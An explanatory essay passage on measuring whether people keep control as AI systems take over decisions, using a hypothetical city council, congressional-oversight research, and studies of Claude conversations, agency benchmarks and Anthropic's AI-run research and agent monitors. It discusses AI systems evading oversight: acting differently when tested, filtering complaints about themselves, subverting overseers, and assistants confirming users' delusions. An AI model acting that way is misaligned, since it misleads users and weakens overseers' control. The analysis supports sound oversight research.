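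Channel capacity and goal-attainment power both fall in the discretion and shortlist cities, because the council now chooses between two futures instead of four. In the discretion city, this assumes that the contract is binding. If the council could cancel it and order one of the four plans its own planners can draw up, and the AI system's two favourites weren't among those four, the council could choose among six futures. Its channel capacity would then be 2.58 bits, more than before it delegated anything. By this measure, a council that can really take a decision back may therefore lose nothing by handing it over.

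The shortlist figures assume that the AI system ignores what the councillors want when it picks the pair. If the councillors could put any plan on the list by asking for it, they would have the full 4 bits, and the shortlist would only reduce how much they had to read.

Channel capacity can also rise while people lose everything they care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four possible goals and three turns. In one version, a robot blocks all four goals but leaves the person a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or do nothing on each turn, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories and the capacity is 9 bits. In the other version, the robot freezes the switches and the person can attain any of the four goals. The person reaches one of the four goals on one of the three turns, or never reaches any, so there are only 13 possible histories and the capacity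 is 3.7 bits. A discretion city could cause the same misleading rise by letting residents vote on the colour of every lamp post. Goal-attainment power would not rise with these votes unless someone had listed lamp-post colours among the goals.

Neither measure falls in the dependent city, because both assume the AI system obeys. Even if Heitzig and Potham's measure included a chance of system failure, that chance would have to exceed 50% before the council's power dropped below the 2 bits it had before delegation.

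Guaranteed power seems to do better, because it holds steady in the assisted city and falls in the other three. In the shortlist city, for example, the council can always vote against the plan it likes least, but it can't be sure of getting any particular plan. But guaranteed power holds steady in the assisted city only because people do the building. If AI systems did it, guaranteed power would fall to 0 in all four cities, which would be as uninformative as joint reachability rising in all four.

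The fallback falls only in the dependent city, partly because we assumed it would. In the discretion and shortlist cities, planners with little to do would probably lose their skills too, and a real city could take several of these courses at once. The decisive coalitions stay the same in the dependent city because an obedient system counts as equipment, not as a member. If the system could refuse, nobody could get anything planned without its agreement.

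Between them, channel capacity and the fallback would reveal the loss in the three cities that have one. But to calculate them, we need to know what would happen if the council ordered something else and what would happen if the AI system disappeared. The ordinary records of a smoothly running city don't contain this information.

### What a low rate of objection can mean

If all four councils approved everything put in front of them for a year, their minutes might look the same. The assisted council might approve every plan because each is exactly what it asked for, and the shortlist council because it doesn't know what else was possible.

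American political scientists have argued over a similar problem with Congress, which leaves the details of many laws to federal agencies. By the early 1980s, a common view was that those agencies had escaped its control. Congress seldom held hearings about their work, approved their budgets and appointments with little discussion, and often knew little about what they did. Weingast and Moran's 1982 article *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* pointed out that we would see the same thing if Congress had full control. Agencies that expect to be punished for straying won't stray, so Congress rarely has to use what the article calls the "club behind the door". Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of anonymous student notes on their later work, describes runaway and controlled agencies as usually "observationally equivalent", meaning that they look the same from outside.

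Weingast and Moran looked for other evidence in the history of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. During the 1970s the FTC tried to restrict advertising aimed at children and sued the country's largest oil companies. In 1979 Congress held hostile hearings on the agency and halted several of its projects. To most observers, this looked like Congress finally reining in an agency that had escaped its control.

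Weingast and Moran argue that the FTC's overseers had changed, not the agency. Only two of the six senators on its oversight subcommittee in 1977 had been on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average rating from a liberal pressure group fell from 57 to 26, while the Senate average fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC still had many cases under way that the old subcommittee would have liked.

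*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) statistically tested the theory that agencies act independently against the theory that Congress controls them. It examined whether the Federal Trade Commission's mix of cases followed the preferences of its congressional oversight subcommittee between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under newer consumer laws, such as one on loan terms, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses. This approach is much better than counting hearings because it tests whether the agent's behaviour changes when the principal's wishes do.

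The political scientist Terry Moe disagreed in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, another set of student notes, he thought the theory showed how Congress could control agencies without showing that it did, and that it ignored the president. Richard Nixon had appointed two successive heads of the FTC who cleared out political appointees and made it an activist agency, so the subcommittee may have got credit for a change that the president made. Moe also rejected the statistics, and the notes on the 1983 paper mention serious problems that led to a new analysis with another colleague. The argument from rare hearings still fails, because both sides could accept that rare hearings fit either theory.

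Moe also asked whose preferences an agency would have to follow to count as controlled, since Congress has committees, parties and two chambers that often disagree. Someone studying the city would face the same question. If the AI system's plans changed after an election, it might be following the council, the mayor or a developer that had noticed the public mood.

Counting how often people overrule an AI system has the same weakness as counting hearings. Suppose councillors overrule 1.8% of its recommendations and never overrule a good one. If 2% of the recommendations are bad, councillors catch nine in ten of those, and the bad ones that get through make up 0.2% of all recommendations. If 20% are bad, councillors catch only 9% of those, and the bad ones that get through make up about 18% of the total. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the system may have improved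 or the councillors may have stopped reading the recommendations.

The research on Congress also suggests when quiet overseers are likely to have control. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue that legislators who seem docile can have a great deal of power, but only if they can learn what the experts working for them have done. McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* describes two ways to learn this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for people to complain, which takes less of their time and directs their attention to problems that voters care about.

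A council could rely on residents' complaints to alert it to bad decisions as long as residents could recognize those decisions and reach a councillor. If the city's AI system also sorted and summarized the complaints, it would control the warnings the council received about the system itself.

Overseers also need a threat they could carry out. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies, and attributes this effect to the implicit threat of legislation. The dependent city's council could hardly threaten to switch off its AI system, because the city would then have no plans at all.

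Even a strong threat is hard to use if several parties must agree to it. McCubbins notes that an agency can protect a decision by pleasing just one party with the power to block new legislation. If the council and the mayor both had to agree to reverse an AI system's decision, the system would need to satisfy only one of them to keep it in place.

### Tests for real control

The most direct test is to change an instruction and see whether the outcome changes. Weingast and Moran had to rely on political changes they didn't control, which is why Moe could suggest another cause. A city council could avoid this problem by taking twenty small decisions where it would be happy with either of two options and choosing which to order by coin toss. If the AI system delivered the ordered option every time, luck would be a poor explanation, because a system that ignored the orders would have about a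 one in a million chance of matching all twenty.

The council would need to vary its instructions at different levels of detail. In the discretion city, switching from growth to conservation changes what people build, but switching from one growth plan to another doesn't. In the shortlist city, the council would have to ask for a plan that wasn't on the list. Even then, the system may follow the council's instructions in small decisions but not in large ones, especially if it can detect that the council is testing it.

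A city could also use its everyday records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower limit on goal revelation, their measure of how much outcomes reveal about a person's goal:

goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Here p is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and q is how often they would attain it by chance. If the council is equally likely to want any of the sixteen plans, q is 1/16. In the assisted city, p is 1, so the lower limit on goal revelation is 4 bits. In the discretion city, p is 1/8, and the lower limit is only 0.04 bits. If the AI system there picks at random, the actual goal revelation is 1 bit. A low limit is therefore a warning, but it doesn't measure how much goal revelation remains.

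If the AI system made sure that the council never got the plan it wanted, p would be 0 and the formula would give a limit of 0.09 bits, higher than in the discretion city. We have to check whether p is above or below chance. The problem is more serious if the AI system has persuaded the council to want plan 7 every year. The council always gets its wish, so the formula gives the full 4 bits, but only because it assumes that the council was equally likely to want any other plan.

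A city could plant errors in an AI system's work to find out whether people are really checking it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending human overseers examples they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. This would distinguish the two cities with the same override rate. With 20 planted errors, overseers who catch 90% would find about 18, while those who catch 9% would find about 2.

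A commenter on the post objects that this test focuses on easily anticipated failures and leaves out institutional reasons oversight fails. People may notice a problem but not act because they fear liability, or they may act too slowly. An inspector might see that a plan puts homes on a flood plain and keep quiet because anyone who stops a project has to justify the delay. If she does report it, her report might go unread until the foundations are laid.

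A city could partly meet this objection by extending the test to record how long someone with authority takes to order a halt after each planted error. But officials who know that a drill carries no liability may act more boldly than they would in a real case, so the test could still make the city look safer than it is.

Running the city without its AI system for a while would test the fallback, and it is the only test here that clearly separates the assisted city from the dependent one. The trial would have to last long enough for people to face the whole job. Planners might get through a week by finishing drawings the AI system had already started, but a full planning season would show whether they could begin a scheme themselves. A trial in a single department could also mislead, because suppliers and other departments could fill the gaps with their own AI systems.

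Another approach is to ask people to predict what the system will do. The post on measuring disempowerment treats people as more disempowered the less they can predict important features of a system's behaviour. It contrasts an artist who can realize a particular vision with somebody who prompts an AI system and picks from the results, which is closer to curating. It also describes someone who is handed a "remote control to the universe" without being told what the buttons do. She would have enormous channel capacity but little power to get what she wanted, like the council that ordered plans by numbers it didn't understand.

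One of the replies compares musical instruments with computer programs that construct sound waves directly. Such programs can make any sound, but most people are better able to make the music they have in mind with a piano. A prediction test would show this difference if people had to say what would happen before they pressed a key or ran a line of code.

A test of whether people can predict outcomes has to ask about the effects of their own choices. A council that signs whatever its AI system has already decided could predict the result perfectly by reading the system's recommendation. It would be more revealing to ask councillors what would happen if they rejected a recommendation, and then have them reject a few to check their predictions. They need to predict only the differences they care about.

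The post suggests adding interviews to the statistics on AI adoption. People's answers can help explain why they approve so much. One councillor might say she approved a plan because she had asked for it, and another that he had only forty seconds to read it. But people can feel in control when they aren't, particularly if they never learn what the AI system left out.

Researchers can also ask the people who carry out decisions. Clinton et al. (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 executives in 128 federal agencies and bureaus to study how much influence Congress and the president had over them. A city could ask its builders and department heads whose wishes they actually follow. Asking the AI system would be less informative, since its developer might have trained it to give a reassuring answer.

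### Why nobody can calculate these measures for a civilization

All the measures need a *world model*, which describes what would happen after every possible action. A single meeting of the council, with three hundred items that can each pass or fail, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible outcomes. We could score each item separately and add the bits only if the items were independent, but they share a budget, and a new tram line changes the value of every housing scheme beside it.

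Heitzig and Potham plan to develop ways to estimate their measure in worlds too large for exact calculation, but they leave training the world model, which they call difficult, to others. They also worry that an inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. Predictions can also change what they predict. If a government announced that citizens could easily manage without AI, it might stop paying to maintain their skills, which would make the announcement false.

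The main difficulty is that calculating people's channel capacity or goal-attainment power requires modeling the AI systems' policies, including how they would respond to orders that nobody has given. If we don't know whether they would obey such orders, we have to assume the answer that we wanted the measure to provide, and more data won't remove this problem. A city can run experiments to learn some of these responses, but a civilization has no second copy to compare itself with, and nobody could safely switch off AI across the world's economy to see what people could still do.

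There is also no agreed list of goals, and a short list can hide a loss of power. If officials counted only growth and conservation as goals, and the original four plans included some of each, the council's goal-attainment power would be 1 bit both before delegation and in the discretion city. Whoever compiled the list for a whole civilization would have to decide which differences between futures matter to billions of people who disagree.

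Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using their lower limit to monitor AI systems but advise against using it to train them, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. The same could happen to any official index of human control, since companies and governments would have an interest in the result. A company could raise its score by giving people more of whatever the index counted.

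Finally, the result can depend on how far ahead one chooses to look. The old council chose one of four ten-year plans, which gave it 2 bits. Suppose the discretion city's contract let the council choose its mandate again each year. In the first year it would have 1 bit, so its control would seem to have fallen. Over ten years, if every choice had a visible effect, it would have 10 bits, and its control would seem to have risen. A longer period isn't always better, because forecasts of AI systems' behavior get less reliable further ahead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also acknowledge that a finite period can't cover goals with no end date, such as ensuring that people never permanently lose control.

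## What do measurements of real AI use show so far?

Nobody can calculate people's empowerment for a whole civilization, but researchers can study how people use particular AI systems. Most of the data so far come from AI companies and cover what people asked for and what the AI systems did. There is much less data on what would have happened if people had asked for something else.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

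*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they were studying their employer's product. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped develop the thesis of gradual disempowerment.

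They needed a definition of disempowerment that they could apply to a single conversation. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might be short of time and have it write a public comment that doesn't express her view.

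This definition takes people's options as given. A prisoner can count as empowered if he understands his position and acts on his values, although he can change very little. So can a council that may choose only between growth and conservation, if it knows this and picks the one it believes in. Losing a skill usually doesn't count as disempowerment either. Sharma and colleagues don't think people lose power when GPS replaces navigation by the stars, so a city whose planners had forgotten how to plan might also count as empowered. But the definition covers a loss that channel capacity doesn't measure. A council that could order any of the sixteen plans, but believed a false flood study, would have 4 bits and still be situationally disempowered.

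A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measures *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. Doctors have this potential too, even if they never misuse their position, because they control a patient's prescriptions and explain her illness to her.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI agrees with questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
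| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user regularly leaves some significant decisions to the AI | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several parts of life |

Two of Anthropic's own models screened and rated the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This check is weaker than it sounds, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

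Severe ratings were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

The rate also varies widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. It appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations about software, which made up roughly 40% of the total. If more people used Claude to write code and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall without anyone being better off.

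Users mostly asked for the responses they got. People who feared they were being persecuted asked Claude to confirm it, and Claude did so emphatically. Others asked what to text someone they were dating, and Claude gave them exact wording, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait before sending it. Few users pushed back, though they did so a little more often over actions than over moral judgments.

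It is hard to say who is in control when someone sends a message that an AI system wrote at her request. She could have asked for a different message or sent nothing, so by the standard of channel capacity she has kept her options. But some users said afterwards the message "wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues count such regret as evidence of actual disempowerment. They found actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations and actual reality distortion in 0.048%, where people had, for example, ended relationships because of beliefs Claude had endorsed. They found no actual distortion of value judgments.

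The study describes these figures as lower bounds. People who regret a message may never tell Claude, and most of those who acted on distorted beliefs went on believing them. The study is therefore least able to detect influence that people never notice, such as a year of slanted briefings that persuades a councillor.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in another set of conversations, in which users had sent Anthropic feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may not be the cause, since different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Nobody knows whether the same increase occurred in the far larger number of conversations without feedback.

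Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of all three kinds. This fits Oberman's model, in which users who rely on an assistant give its answers higher ratings. The finding also matters for training, because companies often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with greater disempowerment potential. They acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to an AI system. Users also usually give a thumbs-up before they have experienced the result.

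The connection to gradual disempowerment is more speculative. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams are more productive, but their human members act on values they wouldn't endorse, important work could drift away from what people want while people still nominally do it. Consumer chats can't test this because they don't show whether such teams win customers or promotions.

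### Testing how assistants treat their users

An assistant's behaviour is easier to compare across companies than its users' lives are. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested 20 language models on how well their answers supported human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by taking action. A model gets a higher score if it does the following:

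- asks a clarifying question when a request leaves out something crucial
- goes along with a user's unusual values instead of steering her towards conventional ones
- corrects a false statement that the user didn't ask about
- declines to make a major life decision for her
- helps her learn without giving away the answer
- turns down a role such as boyfriend or financial adviser

Each behaviour had 500 tests, all with simulated users. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages and scored their quality, and the researchers kept a varied selection of the better ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, then marked the answers, starting from 10 points and subtracting points for each fault.

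In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a puzzling result but didn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked whether she had considered what the statistic measures, suggested a small experiment, and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0 after 18 points of deductions.

The models' overall support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at respecting unusual values. In the tests of unusual values, a user might say that she cares about palindromic numbers and then face a choice between one of them and more money. A model lost points for steering her towards the money. Only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently asked clarifying questions. More capable models weren't consistently more supportive of agency. The ranking is out of date because developers have released many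 newer models since 2025, but anyone can rerun the tests.

Each clarifying question an AI system asks gives people back some of the discretion their instruction left to it. If the system in the discretion case asked three yes-or-no questions, each halving the number of plans left under the mandate, the council would choose the exact plan and have its full 4 bits. But with three hundred decisions to make in two evenings, the council might not want to answer three more questions for each one.

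The scores depend on a contestable view of agency. In the tests on major decisions, the user asks the model to decide for her, explains why, and says she will act on the answer. The model loses points if it decides. Sturgeon and colleagues think that a model knows too little after one message to make such a decision, and that people should be the source of their own actions. Sen, who thinks people can have power even when others make the choices, might object if the model were good at working out what the user wanted. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users could reasonably prefer assistants with lower scores.

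Changing the wording or order of the marking scheme made little difference to the scores. But the benchmark's users are simulated and don't quit jobs or send messages, so it measures whether an assistant gives its user a chance to decide, not whether real users take that chance.

### Measuring what AI agents can change

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for estimating an AI agent's effective empowerment from the text of its interactions. In tests on language games and web browsing, agents with higher estimated empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks, so the method could help researchers track capability without designing a test for every skill.

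Effective empowerment can't divide credit between people and AI systems without some changes. If the council orders each of the sixteen plans equally often and its AI system obeys, the system's actions reveal which plan the city gets, so the system has 4 bits of effective empowerment. It also has 4 bits if the council gives only a mandate that leaves eight plans open and the system picks one at random. A researcher could tell these cases apart by giving the system the same instruction many times. The obedient system would build the same plan every time, for 0 bits, while the other would vary among eight, for 3 bits. But a system that always picked the same plan under a given mandate would also score 0 bits, even though it had chosen that plan itself.

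### An AI company that uses AI to do its research

Anthropic has published figures that allow a rough attempt at attribution within its own organization, where staff use Claude for AI research and development, including work on Claude's successors. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of this work AI performs, how the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

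The first of these measures, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current systems automated each one.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1: Marginal | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up | The work, much as before |
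| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct most of it and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4: Leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) notes that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

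Anthropic made these estimates about itself, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records and using its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Epoch AI calls even its own ratings quite subjective.

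"Leads" is also easy to misread. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report, uses "drives", which suggests that Claude chooses the direction of the research. At level 4, a person still makes the request and approves the result, but the scale doesn't specify how detailed the request is. A council that orders plan 7 and a council that asks for some kind of growth could both have an AI system working at level 4, even though the first council has 4 bits and the second has 1.

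Suppose a researcher used to run ten experiments a month and chose one of sixteen designs for each. Now she chooses between two broad questions for each experiment, and an AI system picks one of eight designs to answer it. If the experiments are independent, we can add up the bits across them.

| | Her bits per experiment | Her total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experiments, which she designs | 4 | 40 | 40 |
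| 20 experiments, AI leads | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 40 experiments, AI leads | 1 | 40 | 160 |
| 120 experiments, AI leads | 1 | 120 | 480 |

The AI system leads in each of the last three rows, and her share of the total is always 25%. But her empowerment falls in the first of them, stays the same in the second and triples in the third. So whether a rise in AI-led work reduces researchers' control depends on how much more work each of them directs.

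METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes the findings. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Human researchers remain in control, and much of the speed-up comes from their use of AI as a research assistant, but METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

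Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that meant they directed 12 times as many experiments, they would be in the last row of the table. But the figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and someone could finish 12 times as much work without making more decisions, by approving whatever Claude proposed.

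The evidence that people remain in control is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. He also summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If so, leading 26% of the work gives Claude much less than 26% of the influence over what the next model is like.

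Reviewers with access to a company's internal data can still disagree with the company about what its models can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's oversight figures show how little of its AI agents' work people could inspect themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 that month. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, while about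 50 cases a week went to people.

A low rate of blocking is as hard to interpret as a low rate of overruling. People's control over the 30,000 agents depends heavily on the automated monitors, which could have the same flaws as the agents if they run on the same model.

According to The Decoder, human review of code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic earlier in 2026. This suggests that reviewers were taking time over their work, but they could have done so and still changed very little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several other measures, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Records of researchers' time would help show whether someone directing 120 experiments still thought about each one. Records of subversion would provide some evidence about whether the agents do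 as people ask when they have a chance not to.

On present evidence, the rise from under 1% to 26% fits people extending their reach better than people losing control. This is mainly because of METR's findings, since the index alone is consistent with either reading. The reach also belongs to a small group of people. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, as The Decoder describes it, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while humans keep control of the direction. Those 100 people would be greatly empowered, but everyone else could have less say than before.

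### Economic, cultural and political indicators

For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators of human influence. In the economy, they would track AI's and labor's shares of output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would measure how much of the most widely consumed content is made mainly by AI. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in law, policy and security, and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes.

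Several of these would be hard to turn into official statistics. National accounts divide income between labor and capital and have no separate line for AI. An AI system receives no wage and owns nothing, so the value it adds shows up as company profit, higher pay for the people who use it, or lower prices for customers. Someone would have to estimate AI's share, and the estimate would depend on the same choices that made it hard to divide credit between the council and its planning system.

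Labor's share of income is easier to track. A large fall would be a warning, but it wouldn't show by itself that people had become less powerful. Suppose AI raises a city's income from 100 to 400, and total wages rise from 60 to 120. Labor's share has halved to 30%, but workers can buy twice as much as before if prices haven't changed. Residents might also own the companies through their pension funds and vote on how to run them. In another city, labor's share might stay at 60% because the law requires a human signature on every decision, even though the people who sign have no time to read them.

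Adoption figures are even less informative. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write their speeches. Adoption figures would include both a member who dictates her argument and uses the assistant to tidy the grammar, and one who asks it what she ought to think about the bill.

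A better economic statistic would record how much people leave to the AI system. Anthropic (2026) added a measure of this kind to its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The company asked Claude questions about anonymized conversations from November 2025, including how much autonomy the user had given it. This is close to a measure of discretion, but it doesn't show why a user leaves a great deal to Claude. She may not care how it does the job, or she may no longer know enough to give more precise instructions.

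The cultural and political indicators have similar gaps. A film-maker who uses AI to produce exactly the scene she imagined adds to the amount of AI-made content, and so does a company that floods a video site with whatever keeps people watching. Legislation can become more complex without AI, and AI assistants could make complex laws easier for citizens to understand.

Tracking whether democratic processes still affect outcomes would be more useful, because it concerns what changes when people choose differently. Researchers could study whether spending and regulation change after an election replaces the government, much as Weingast and Moran studied whether an agency's cases followed the views of its overseers. They would face Moe's objection to that study, that something else may have caused the change. If nothing changed, they would have to find out whether the new government was taking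 the same AI advice as the old one or whether voters had wanted the same policies.
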